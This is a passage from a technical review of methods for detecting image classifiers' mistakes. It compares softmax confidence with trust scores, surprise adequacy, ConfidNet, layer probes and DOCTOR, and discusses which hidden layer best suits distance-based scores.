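The trust score doesn't always help most when accuracy is low. It did badly on TissueMNIST, where the network was right on only 66% of images, compared with 90% for a network that identified organs in CT scans. The reason may be where the distances are measured. A nearest-neighbour rule on raw inputs doesn't depend on the network, so it can work well even when the network is poor. But distances in the penultimate layer are less useful when the network separates the classes badly.

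The largest of the three comparisons tested DSA instead of the trust score. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) trained 100 networks on each of four datasets. They computed DSA from hidden activations (1,600 per image on MNIST) and sorted the test inputs from most to least suspicious.

They scored each order by its APFD (average percentage of faults detected), which is high when the mistakes come early. A random order scores about 50%. The corrupted test sets mix ordinary inputs with ones altered by blur, noise, typing errors and the like.

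| Dataset | MSP, ordinary | DSA, ordinary | MSP, corrupted | DSA, corrupted | Time for MSP | Time for DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 92.5% | 88.1% | 69.7% | 1 s | 1,060 s |
| Clothing pictures | 86.4% | 76.7% | 72.3% | 71.5% | 2 s | 1,012 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% | 57.9% | 3 s | 1,143 s |
| Film reviews | 73.5% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 65.2% | 3 s | 43 s |

MSP had the best score in all eight comparisons. Even a perfect ordering falls short of 100% by about half the error rate, so the scores are hard to compare across datasets. The CIFAR-10 networks classified about 69% of images correctly, so a perfect ordering would score about 85%. Taking this into account, the scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 images correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.80 for MSP and 0.66 for DSA.

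MSP can beat a distance taken from the same network even when that network is mediocre, as these CIFAR-10 networks were. But the margin varies. Byun and colleagues had found DSA almost level with a softmax score on handwriting. DSA is also an imperfect stand-in for the trust score, because it doesn't measure how close the input itself is to another class.

### What a learned score can add

ConfidNet's results show that a network can sometimes contain more information about its mistakes than MSP does. ConfidNet is designed to estimate the true class probability, the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If a classifier gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", its MSP is 0.70 but its true class probability is 0.25.

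A true class probability above 1/2 means that the prediction is right, because no other class can have more. With K classes, a value below 1/K means that it is wrong, because some class must have at least 1/K. Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so ConfidNet has to learn to estimate this probability:

1. Freeze the trained classifier.
2. Attach a small network of five layers to its penultimate layer.
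3. Train the small network on labelled images to output the classifier's true class probability.
4. Copy the classifier's earlier layers and fine-tune the copy together with the small network. The original classifier still makes the predictions.

Step 3 gives the small network a number to learn for every image, not just a label of right or wrong. This helps when the classifier makes few mistakes on its training data.

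ConfidNet beat MSP in all five image classification tests, by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points of AUROC. Some of the gain came from the new features created in step 4, not the classifier's existing layer. On CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve for mistakes was 71.3% without step 4, the same as for MSP, and 73.6% with it. But on the small MNIST image network, the version without step 4 already scored 44.5%, compared with 36.1% for MSP. That network's penultimate layer evidently contained useful information that MSP left out, although the trust score did no better than MSP there.

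Later tests were less favourable to ConfidNet. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods from several research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. They used the AURC, which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. It is lower when the classifier is more accurate or the score ranks its predictions better. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.53% and MSP 0.56%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, ConfidNet had 14.3% and MSP 6.2%.

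Jaeger and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to a class's average and adjusts for how the activations vary together, but not the trust score. In a vision transformer, the distance did worse than MSP, with an AURC of 0.15% against 0.10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% against 1.4% on CIFAR-100. It did better than MSP in most of the tests that added images from classes absent from training. When they trained a network on only some of the ten house-number digits and then showed it the others too, the distance had an AURC of 12.4%, against 14.7% for MSP. None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax scores across the full range of tests.

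They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability of 0.999999999 rounds to 1. Two predictions with gaps of 20 and 30 between their top two logits therefore both get an MSP of exactly 1, and their order is lost. With their vision transformer on CIFAR-10, about 82% of predictions got an MSP of exactly 1. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing the network. Accurate networks are especially prone to this problem, so a distance may appear to beat their MSP only because of rounding.

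More recent work still uses MSP as the baseline and sometimes as the method itself. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the MSP formula but changes the training. To make the model less overconfident, it creates artificial image features and pushes them away from the features of the known categories. This avoids searching a reference set, but it doesn't help someone who can't retrain the classifier.

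### Adding distance to confidence

A score that does worse than MSP on its own can still improve the ranking when combined with it. In the example below, A, B and C are correct predictions, and D and E are mistakes. Higher scores mean more trust. Each distance score has an AUROC of 0.67 by itself, but the two have opposite effects when added to MSP.

| Prediction | MSP | Distance score 1 | MSP + score 1 | Distance score 2 | MSP + score 2 |
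|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.9 | 1.89 |
| B (correct) | 0.90 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| C (correct) | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| D (mistake) | 0.85 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| E (mistake) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

MSP's only error is ranking D above C. Score 1 is wrong for E but right for D, and MSP is right for E, so the sum of the two ranks all five correctly. Score 2 is too high for D, as MSP is, so adding it to MSP also moves D above B.

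Giving the distance scores a small weight is safer. If each counts for only a tenth as much, score 1 still produces a perfect ranking, while score 2 leaves the AUROC at 0.83.

Adding distance to a classifier's own probabilities can help or harm. In the TrustVLM experiments, similarity measured by an outside encoder did worse than MSP when the similarity was used alone, but adding it to MSP improved the ranking. *ShiftGuard* describes a case where adding distance did harm, with the distance taken from the penultimate layer of a network trained on the task's own labels.

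The network was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was right on 92.92% of the test images and wrong on 708. The experiment continued as follows:

1. Take another 1,000 images and keep the 931 that the network classifies correctly.
2. Rescale each of the 512 penultimate activations so that all of them vary by a similar amount, then average the activations of each class to get its centroid.
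3. Measure the distance from each new image to the centroid of its predicted class.
4. On a further 1,000 images, which include 76 mistakes, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the network is wrong. Its inputs are MSP, the entropy of the probabilities, and the distance.

The table shows how well each score ranked the test predictions, and how many mistakes remained among the most trusted ones.

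| Score | AUROC | Mistakes in top 5,000 | Mistakes in top 8,000 | Mistakes in top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Misclassified images lay farther on average from the centroid of their predicted class than correctly classified images did (0.71 against 0.56), so distance contained some information about mistakes. But adding it lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for this drop, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. The experiment used only one training run, however, and another network might behave differently.

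The weaker ranking also reduced how many predictions a user could safely accept. *ShiftGuard* chose thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%, with a statistical guarantee based on separate labelled images. With 1,000 of these images, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test predictions, and entropy combined with distance accepted 80.6%. With 250, entropy accepted 70.8%, but none of the thresholds tried for distance alone or for the combination met the guarantee.

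The rank correlation between distance and confidence is about 0.39, which is too low for distance to be simply repeating the probabilities. Entropy does nearly repeat them. Its rank correlation with MSP rounds to 1.000, and adding it hardly changed the ranking. Distance ranked the predictions quite differently from MSP, and many of the differences were wrong, so noise seems to describe the problem better than repetition does.

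The way the regression combines the scores may have made the noise more damaging. Most correct predictions had an MSP very close to 1, but a few had much lower values, so the standard deviation of MSP was 0.074. An MSP of 0.99 implies a hundred times the chance of error that 0.9999 does, but the two values are only 0.13 standard deviations apart, so ordinary variation in distance can easily outweigh the difference.

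This fits the results in the table. Distance did the most harm among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, where MSP values are close together, and almost none once 9,000 were accepted. *ShiftGuard* suggests combining the ranks of the scores instead of the raw values, but does not test this.

The paper also cautions that a trust score, a nearest-neighbour distance or a full Mahalanobis distance might behave differently from the distance it uses. That distance, like the similarity in TrustVLM, does not take the other classes into account, so it does not show when an image is almost as close to one of them.

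### Stronger distances and confident mistakes

Poor distance measures can't explain all the negative results. Corbière et al. and Bernhardt et al. both tested the trust score itself, and it did not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

A more serious objection is that these comparisons provide little evidence about where to measure distance. Bernhardt and colleagues and *ShiftGuard* used the penultimate layer, which is so close to the output that distance there can add little new information. None of the experiments tried every layer of the same network or compared its layers with a strong outside encoder. But using more layers doesn't always help, since MACS used up to 25 and still had a lower AUROC than MSP.

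The sceptical view also assumes that the network learned from correct labels and is working on familiar data. It doesn't hold when the training labels are wrong, and the results of Jaeger and colleagues suggest that it can also fail on images from new classes.

Defenders of distance can also object that AUROC hides the mistakes that matter most because it averages over all predictions. Suppose that 90 of a network's 100 mistakes have a low MSP and rank below 95% of the correct predictions, while the other ten are confident and rank below only half of them. The AUROC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905. A second score that ranks every mistake below 90% of the correct predictions has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.900, even though it is far better at finding the ten confident mistakes. If people already review every prediction with a low MSP, those ten are the only mistakes another score could help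 them catch.

The results of Corbière and colleagues contain a small sign of such a hidden gain. On the simplest MNIST network, the trust score and MSP had almost the same AUROC, but the area under the precision-recall curve for mistakes was 52.1% for the trust score and 47.3% for MSP. This measure gives more weight to the predictions that a score ranks as most suspicious. But on the other four networks, MSP was ahead on this measure too, by 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

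The results of *ShiftGuard* also count against the objection, since adding distance put more mistakes in the most trusted half of the predictions. But they don't show whether distance could help within a group of equally confident predictions. A more direct test would keep only predictions with an MSP above, for example, 0.99 and measure how well distance separates the mistakes from the correct predictions. This would need a very large test set. In *ShiftGuard*, the half of the predictions with the highest MSP contained only eight mistakes, so collecting 100 such mistakes would take about 125,000 test images.

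## Why the most informative layer varies

Deeper layers generally worked better in Inception-v3, and a layer just past the middle was best in Mistral-7B. In the smaller image networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, the last two layers worked about equally well. The theorem in their 2018 paper helps explain these differences because it sets out the conditions a space must meet for a trust score computed there to be reliable. As data pass through a network, some of these conditions become easier to meet and others harder.

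### What the guarantee assumes

Jiang and colleagues assume that most examples of each class lie in a high-density region, and that the reference set is a random sample of the data. They also assume that if an input is closer to one class's region than to another's by more than some margin γ, it is more likely to belong to the closer class. With γ = 0.1, an input at distance 0.8 from the cats' region and 1 from the dogs' must be more likely to be a cat than a dog. If the distances are 0.95 and 1, either class could be more likely.

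Under these assumptions, and with enough reference examples, a very low trust score means the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class, and a very high score means they agree. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, so the theorem covers only disagreement with it, which Jiang and colleagues call an "unreasonable decision".

How extreme the score must be depends on how accurately the reference set locates the regions. Let a be the true distance from the input to the predicted class's region, b the true distance to the nearest other region, and ε the largest error in locating a region. The theorem guarantees disagreement when

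trust score < 1 − γ − ε/(a + ε) × (b/a + 1)

Suppose γ = 0.1, a = 2 and b = 1, so the true ratio is 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.83, and a score of 0.5 is conclusive. Raising ε to 1 lowers the right-hand side to 0.4, which makes the same score inconclusive.

The theorem also requires the density filter to remove a larger share of each class than the share of stray examples in the data. It therefore doesn't strictly cover a score computed with the filter off. The filter is off by default in Google's code, and Jiang and colleagues kept it off for their larger image datasets.

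### The effect of dimension

The error ε depends on the number of reference examples, n, and on the intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although each point on it has three coordinates.

Ignoring constants, the main term in the bound on ε is n^(−1/(2d)). For 10,000 examples, it is 0.1 when d = 2 and about 0.79 when d = 20. These values aren't distances, because the constants are missing. Halving the term takes 16 times as many examples when d = 2 and about a trillion times as many when d = 20. The bound's second term depends on how steeply the density falls at the edge of a region, and it is smaller than the main term when d is large and k is well chosen. The actual error may be much lower than this upper bound.

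The number of coordinates doesn't appear in this term. Jiang and colleagues proved that this holds even when some of the data are noise spread over every coordinate. So a layer with 4,096 activations isn't necessarily worse than one with 512.

### The same assumptions in a hidden layer

Jiang and colleagues do not work out what their assumptions mean in a hidden layer, so the argument here is an inference from their theorem, not a published result. It raises two problems.

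One reason is that a layer may have discarded information. Suppose a layer gives the same activations to 70 cats and 30 dogs whose pixels differ. The best classifier working from the pixels could label all 100 correctly, but the best one working from those activations would call them all cats. If the network also calls them all cats, a high trust score in that layer correctly indicates that the network agrees with the best classifier for that layer, yet 30 of the predictions are wrong.

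Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can't recover information that earlier layers lost. The accuracy of the best possible classifier on a layer's activations therefore can't rise with depth. This favours early layers, but trust scores also need distances that reflect class, which favours late ones. The best compromise can easily differ from one network to another.

The other problem is that the reference examples are the same ones the classifier learned from. This does not matter in pixel space, because the guarantee holds for all classifiers at once. But training shapes a hidden layer around those examples, so their activations are no longer a random sample of the activations that new inputs will produce. If training pulls the known dogs to within 0.1 of their average while new dogs lie up to 1 away, the dogs' region estimated from the reference set will be too small,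 and adding more training examples may not correct this.

Labelled examples kept out of training avoid the problem, and Jiang and colleagues allow validation data as a reference set, but there are usually fewer of these examples. Going from 50,000 examples to 5,000 raises n^(−1/(2d)) from 0.07 to 0.12 at d = 2, but only from 0.76 to 0.81 at d = 20. So in high dimensions, a small held-out set may be a better choice than a large training set.

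### Measured dimension across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated how this dimension changes through the layers of 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. Their method uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In high dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance that the two distances are nearly equal. If points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds 2^(1/d) for half of the points, so d can be estimated from the observed ratios.

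In most of the networks, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell steadily. For the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, about 20% to 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, it ranged from about 12 to 25. The table also shows what these estimates would imply for distances.

| Space | Estimated dimension | Typical ratio of second to first neighbour distance | n^(−1/(2d)) for 10,000 examples |
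|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sheet, for comparison | 2 | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Last hidden layer, ResNet-152 | 12 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| Last hidden layer, AlexNet | 25 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Peak in VGG and ResNet networks | about 110 | 1.006 | 0.96 |

The peak figures come from images of single classes, while the last-layer figures come from a mixture of classes, so the two sets are not exactly comparable. Ansuini and colleagues also warn that estimates above about 20 are lower bounds.

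Across the 14 networks, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to have a lower error rate on test images (correlation 0.94). Late layers therefore seem to suit nearest-neighbour searches best in the networks that make the fewest mistakes. The fall in dimension also depends on the labels having a pattern. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits with shuffled labels, the estimated dimension grew in the second half of the network.

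### A correction from 2026

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the early rise cannot be a rise in the true dimension. Almost every standard layer is Lipschitz, meaning it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a layer can bend or flatten the data but can't add an independent direction, just as crumpling a sheet of paper doesn't turn it into a solid block. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall with depth. Because the estimates rise anyway, they aren't reliable even for comparing layers.

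One explanation for the rise is that the input varies much more in some directions than in others. Suppose 100 points are spread across a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Neighbouring points are about 10 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects the distances and the estimated dimension is close to 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit, the estimate rises to 2, although the strip already had two dimensions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes this effect, but in its artificial data the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth from the start.

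Ansuini and colleagues had produced the effect deliberately by adding a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, which lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these images showed the early rise, but the same network trained on the original images didn't. The first layers had apparently reduced the influence of brightness, which doesn't help identify the digit.

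Schulte and Rügamer found a similar rise in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. If distances of 1 and 2 become 11 and 12, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.09 and the estimated dimension goes up. The estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variation is spread across directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mainly reflect this evenness.

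The term n^(−1/(2d)) in the theorem depends on the true dimension, so it never gets worse in later layers, although the constants can. The early peak is still a practical warning for trust scores, because the estimates come directly from ratios of neighbour distances. Where a second neighbour is typically less than 1% farther away than the first, a small disturbance can change which example is nearest. The effect on a trust score depends on how far apart the classes are, because the score compares neighbours from different classes. Neither paper tested trust scores.

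### Where the neighbours settle

Even clear differences in distance do not help if the nearest examples belong to the wrong class. Baldock and colleagues show when that happens by measuring prediction depth, the point from which the neighbours' vote matches the network's final answer in every later layer. On average, predictions settled earliest on pictures of clothing, then on house numbers, then on CIFAR-10, and latest on CIFAR-100, so a layer that is deep enough for an easy task may be too early for a harder one.

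They also compared each image's prediction depth when it was in the training set with its depth when they held it out, and identified four extreme kinds of image. They did not test trust scores, so the last column of the table, which covers them, is an inference.

| Kind of image | Neighbours in early layers | Neighbours in late layers | Where a trust score could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
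| Easy | True class | True class | There is rarely a mistake to find |
| Looks like a different class | Wrong class | Wrong class | Nowhere |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | True class | Usually the wrong class | In an early or middle layer |
| Ambiguous | No clear class | Predicted class, which is sometimes right | Perhaps in an early layer, as a score near 1 |

In CIFAR-10, pictures of birds flying against a blue sky tended to resemble aeroplanes from the network's first layers onward. Some birds, including ostriches, were ambiguous unless the network had been trained on their labels.

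For the 100 images closest to this third extreme, the network was right only 25% of the time, while a vote among the nearest neighbours at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that a middle layer can contain the correct answer when the output is wrong. But the choice of images favours the middle layer, because Baldock and colleagues picked them partly on the basis that the neighbour vote settled on the true class at an early layer when the images were in the training set. The result doesn't show how common such mistakes are, or how to recognise them without the labels.

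### Neural collapse

The penultimate layer can undergo a more drastic change. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue training after they already classify every training image correctly. They found four related changes, which they call neural collapse:

1. The activations of each class shrink towards their average.
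2. The class averages move to equal distances from the overall average and spread as far apart in angle as possible.
3. The weights that produce each class's logit line up with that class's average.
4. The network's decision becomes the class with the nearest average.

If collapse were complete, the reference examples of each class would all be at one point. By the fourth property, the point nearest an input would always belong to the predicted class. A trust score in that layer could therefore never fall below 1, even when the network was wrong.

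The score would also overlap heavily with the network's probabilities. Let dⱼ be the distance from the input to the average of class j. If the weights are c times the class averages, the averages have equal length and the added constants play no part, then a little algebra gives

zⱼ − zₖ = (c/2) × (dₖ² − dⱼ²)

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, which are then the same as the differences between squared distances, apart from a constant. The trust score also depends on the overall distance. If one input is at distances 1 and 2 from the two nearest averages, the squared distances differ by 3 and the trust score is 2. If another is at distances 10 and 10.15, the squared distances still differ by about 3, but the trust score is only 1.015. With two classes, both inputs have almost the same MSP, although the second is much farther from both averages. This may partly explain why distances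 in late layers help more with unfamiliar inputs than with ordinary mistakes.

Real networks only approach this state, and mainly on their training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) compares the variation within classes to the variation between class averages. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the activations collapsed for training images but not for test images. This is direct evidence that reference activations taken from the training data can differ from those of new inputs.

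With larger training sets, collapse was weaker on training data and stronger on test data, which narrowed the difference between them. Hui and colleagues also found that more collapse could make the last layer's features less useful for another task, which fits the idea that the layer discards information. A network trained for less than one pass through its data, as many large models are, doesn't fit its training set closely enough to collapse, so its penultimate layer may suit a trust score better than that of a small network trained for many passes.

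Some collapse also happens earlier in the network. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023), the variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off. If the later layers add little clustering but can still discard information, the layer where the levelling-off begins would be a sensible first choice for a trust score, though the paper did not test this.

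CIFAR-100 was an exception because training did not significantly reduce the variation within its classes. That may be one reason Jiang and colleagues had such poor results with trust scores on CIFAR-100, though the two papers used different networks.

Researchers have also begun to use neural collapse to look for a classifier's mistakes. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the geometry of collapse to choose which inputs to test first. It tracks the angles between the classes' weights as a practical substitute for the geometry of the activations.

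### Information that distances miss

A layer may contain the necessary information in a form that distances don't reflect. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, found a clear case in networks that classify skin lesions. The networks learned the diagnoses from ISIC, a collection of images mostly taken through a skin magnifier. A second collection, PAD-UFES, contains ordinary clinical photographs. Training also pushed the networks to make the two collections hard to tell apart, so that the type of image would not influence the diagnosis.

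Tran examined 13 trained networks, each of which reduces an image to 16 numbers. They differed in how strongly training separated information about the lesion from information about its context. He then tested whether various scores could tell PAD-UFES images from ISIC test images, using the same 16 numbers each time:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.40 |
| Cosine distance to the nearest class average | 0.42 |
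| Distance to the 10th-nearest neighbour | 0.41 |
| Energy, a confidence score based on the logits | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression trained to tell the collections apart | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| Random forest trained to tell the collections apart | 0.80 to 0.82 |

The ranges for the trained classifiers cover the three strengths of separation. All the distance scores did worse than guessing because the unfamiliar PAD-UFES photographs were closer to the known classes than the ISIC test images were. In the networks without the added separation, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6 for PAD-UFES and 13.5 for ISIC. Reversing the score would change an AUROC of 0.40 to one of 0.60, still well below the trained classifiers. Knowing to reverse it would also require examples from both collections.

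The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained classifiers had labelled examples of exactly the difference they were meant to detect. But it still shows that the 16 numbers contained information that distances did not pick up. An ordinary ResNet-50 with 2,048 numbers per image did far better, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for distances and over 0.97 for trained classifiers. Tran had only one such network, though, and it also differed in architecture and training, so this doesn't prove that the special training caused the failure.

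The result is an extreme case, since the photographs came from the same collection that training was meant to make indistinguishable. It also concerns out-of-distribution inputs rather than ordinary mistakes, and Tran did not test a trust score. Still, it is a reason not to choose a layer for measuring distances by how well a trained classifier performs there.

### The cost of a bad choice

The choice of layer can matter a lot. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* cites experiments by Kim and colleagues in which the best layer of one network detected out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.99, while another layer of the same network reached only 0.82. The chance of wrongly ranking a random pair of one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution input was therefore 1% with the best layer and 18% with the other.

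This example, like the skin-lesion audit, involves unfamiliar inputs, and the loss for ordinary mistakes could be smaller or larger. The review also found that retraining the same network from a different random start can change surprise scores considerably. A layer that looks best in one training run may do so partly by chance, so a comparison of layers should cover several runs.

### What probably decides the best layer

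The architecture matters, but similar networks behave alike. The estimated dimension peaked at about the same relative depth in VGG and ResNet networks with between 11 and 152 layers. Baldock and colleagues found that the prediction depths of individual images agreed more closely between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 than between VGG-16 and a fully connected network. Within a family of networks, a relative depth, as in "try a layer two-thirds of the way through", may therefore carry over better than a layer number. But both findings describe how networks process images, and neither shows which layer is best for detecting mistakes.

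There is more direct evidence that the best layer depends on the kind of error. The third kind of image that Baldock and colleagues describe requires an early or middle layer, while no layer helps with the second kind. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best layer also depended on the attack. A layer chosen to detect attacks or unfamiliar inputs may therefore be poor at detecting ordinary mistakes.

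The best evidence on how the reference set affects the choice of layer concerns wrong labels. Baldock and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the training images. The mislabelled images' neighbours tended to favour the original class in earlier layers and the assigned class in later ones. This agrees with Dey and Islam's finding that a late layer can hide wrong labels. If the labels are unreliable, an earlier layer is probably safer. With clean labels, it matters more whether the reference examples were part of the training data, but the experiments on collapse measured only the activations, not the effect on a trust score.

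Scaling clearly matters when a method combines layers. Schulte and Rügamer found that the activation vectors of the three language models grew longer from layer to layer, which would let the late layers dominate an average like Liang and colleagues'. They also found that a normalisation step drastically changed the last layer, which may make it a poor guide to the layers just before it. Within one layer, only uneven scaling can change the trust score, and the evidence that it matters in practice is mixed. In Tran's networks, the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variation grew from about 75 to 5,300 as the separation strengthened, but the AUROC of the distance scores hardly changed.

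Compressing the activations can also change which layer looks best. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues estimated a dimension of about 18, but PCA needed about 200 directions to keep 90% of the variation, because the data lie on a curved surface. Cutting such a layer to 20 numbers with PCA therefore discards more than the estimate of 18 suggests. A method that can follow curves keeps more information but still loses some. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, trained a network to compress a 512-number ResNet representation to its estimated dimension of 19, and accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. Testing the layers without compression as well, or at several levels of it, would show whether the same layer still comes out ahead.

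## When access to the network's internals improves detection

An experiment must keep the classifier and its predictions the same and change only the detector's inputs to show what information a network's hidden layers add beyond its probabilities. The clearest such experiment uses a trained detector rather than a distance.

### Reading the output or every layer

Chen and colleagues compared detectors that use only a classifier's output probabilities with detectors that also use its hidden layers. Both are meta-models, small models that learn from a classifier's past successes and failures to predict whether its next answer will be right.

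1. Divide the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Use 30,000 to train the classifier (a ResNet), 10,000 to train the meta-models and 10,000 to tune the settings.
2. Freeze the classifier and attach a linear probe to each of 17 layers, the last of which is the output. A probe is a minimal classifier. It multiplies a layer's activations by a table of weights, adds offsets and applies a softmax.
3. Run the 10,000 meta-model images through the classifier and record whether each prediction matches the label.
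4. Train one meta-model to predict this from the ten output probabilities, and another to predict it from the ten outputs of each probe, 170 numbers in all.
5. Measure how well each meta-model ranks the predictions on the 10,000 test images.

They ran the experiment with correct training labels, and again after replacing 30% of them with random wrong ones. The test labels stayed correct. The classifier's accuracy was 90.4% with the correct training labels and 77.4% after the replacement. The table shows the AUROCs for two types of meta-model: logistic regression and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

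| Detector | Correct training labels | 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Output probabilities, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Output probabilities, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Probes, boosted trees | 0.91 | 0.88 |

With correct labels, reading the layers did not improve detection, and it made the logistic regression worse. Chen and colleagues could not explain the drop. The regression had 170 inputs and only about 1,000 mistakes to learn from, but a version that favours using few inputs did no better.

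With wrong labels, the probes raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88. The gain over MSP alone was 0.14, but 0.06 of that came from learning from past mistakes, which requires only output access.

At a threshold that accepts 70% of the correct predictions, 95% of the accepted predictions were right with the probes and 87% with MSP. On 10,000 images, that is about 285 accepted mistakes with the probes and 810 with MSP.

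### Why the detector turned to earlier layers

Chen and colleagues also measured which inputs the boosted trees relied on. With correct labels, the most important were the two leading classes' scores from layer 17, the output. With wrong labels, the trees barely used layer 17. They relied most on layer 16 and also used layers 12 to 15.

Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong labels harm the output most because training exposes it to them directly, while earlier layers keep more robust features. This fits Baldock and colleagues' finding that mislabelled images tend to stay near their original class in earlier layers.

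But much of the gain might come from refitting the network's last step, not from using layers 12 to 15. The probe at layer 16 does nearly the same job as that step, with weights fitted to 10,000 other images. Those images also have wrong labels, but the network was not trained on those labels. Chen and colleagues did not test layer 16 alone.

The probes worked well even though the meta-models learned from poor examples. A correct prediction counted as a mistake if the image's label was wrong. If accuracy on the meta-model images matched the test accuracy, about 2,300 correct predictions counted as mistakes, alongside 2,200 real ones.

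A trust score would probably work less well with this kind of noise. If 30% of the reference labels are wrong at random, a dog's ten nearest neighbours include about three dogs with other labels. The nearest example with another label is then almost as close as the nearest one labelled "dog", so the score is near 1 even for a correct prediction. To prevent this, the density filter would have to remove at least 30% of each class. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hidden layers can contain useful information, but not that a trust score could extract it.

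### What the probabilities can still offer

MSP uses only the largest probability, so beating it doesn't prove that a detector needs the hidden layers. DOCTOR, the method of Granese and colleagues, uses all the probabilities by adding up their squares:

G = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

G is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities are the same. Suppose a classifier gives one image probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The MSP is 0.6 for both, but G is 0.52 for the first and 0.44 for the second.

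On four image datasets, the AUROC of this score was at most 0.002 higher than that of MSP. The gains on customer and film reviews were larger, up to 0.023, but they are doubtful. Granese and colleagues also tested a second score that only rearranges MSP, so it must rank predictions identically and have the same AUROC. Yet they report an AUROC of 0.897 for it and 0.874 for MSP on one set of reviews, and 0.685 and 0.938 on CIFAR-10. These differences must come from how they calculated the AUROC, so a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 may not show that one score detects mistakes better than another.

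Using gradients, which show how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, brought a larger improvement. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction the gradients indicate raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.940 to 0.952. Computing gradients normally requires a copy of the network, so this method needs more than access to the network's outputs.

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, introduced Rel-U, which learns which classes a classifier tends to confuse. It adds up the products of the probabilities for every pair of different classes, with a weight for each pair:

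Rel-U score = Σ d(i, j) × pᵢ × pⱼ

The weight d(i, j) is high if classes i and j tend to have large probabilities together when the classifier is wrong, and low if they do so when it is right. If every weight is 1, the score is 1 − G, so it gives the same ranking as DOCTOR.

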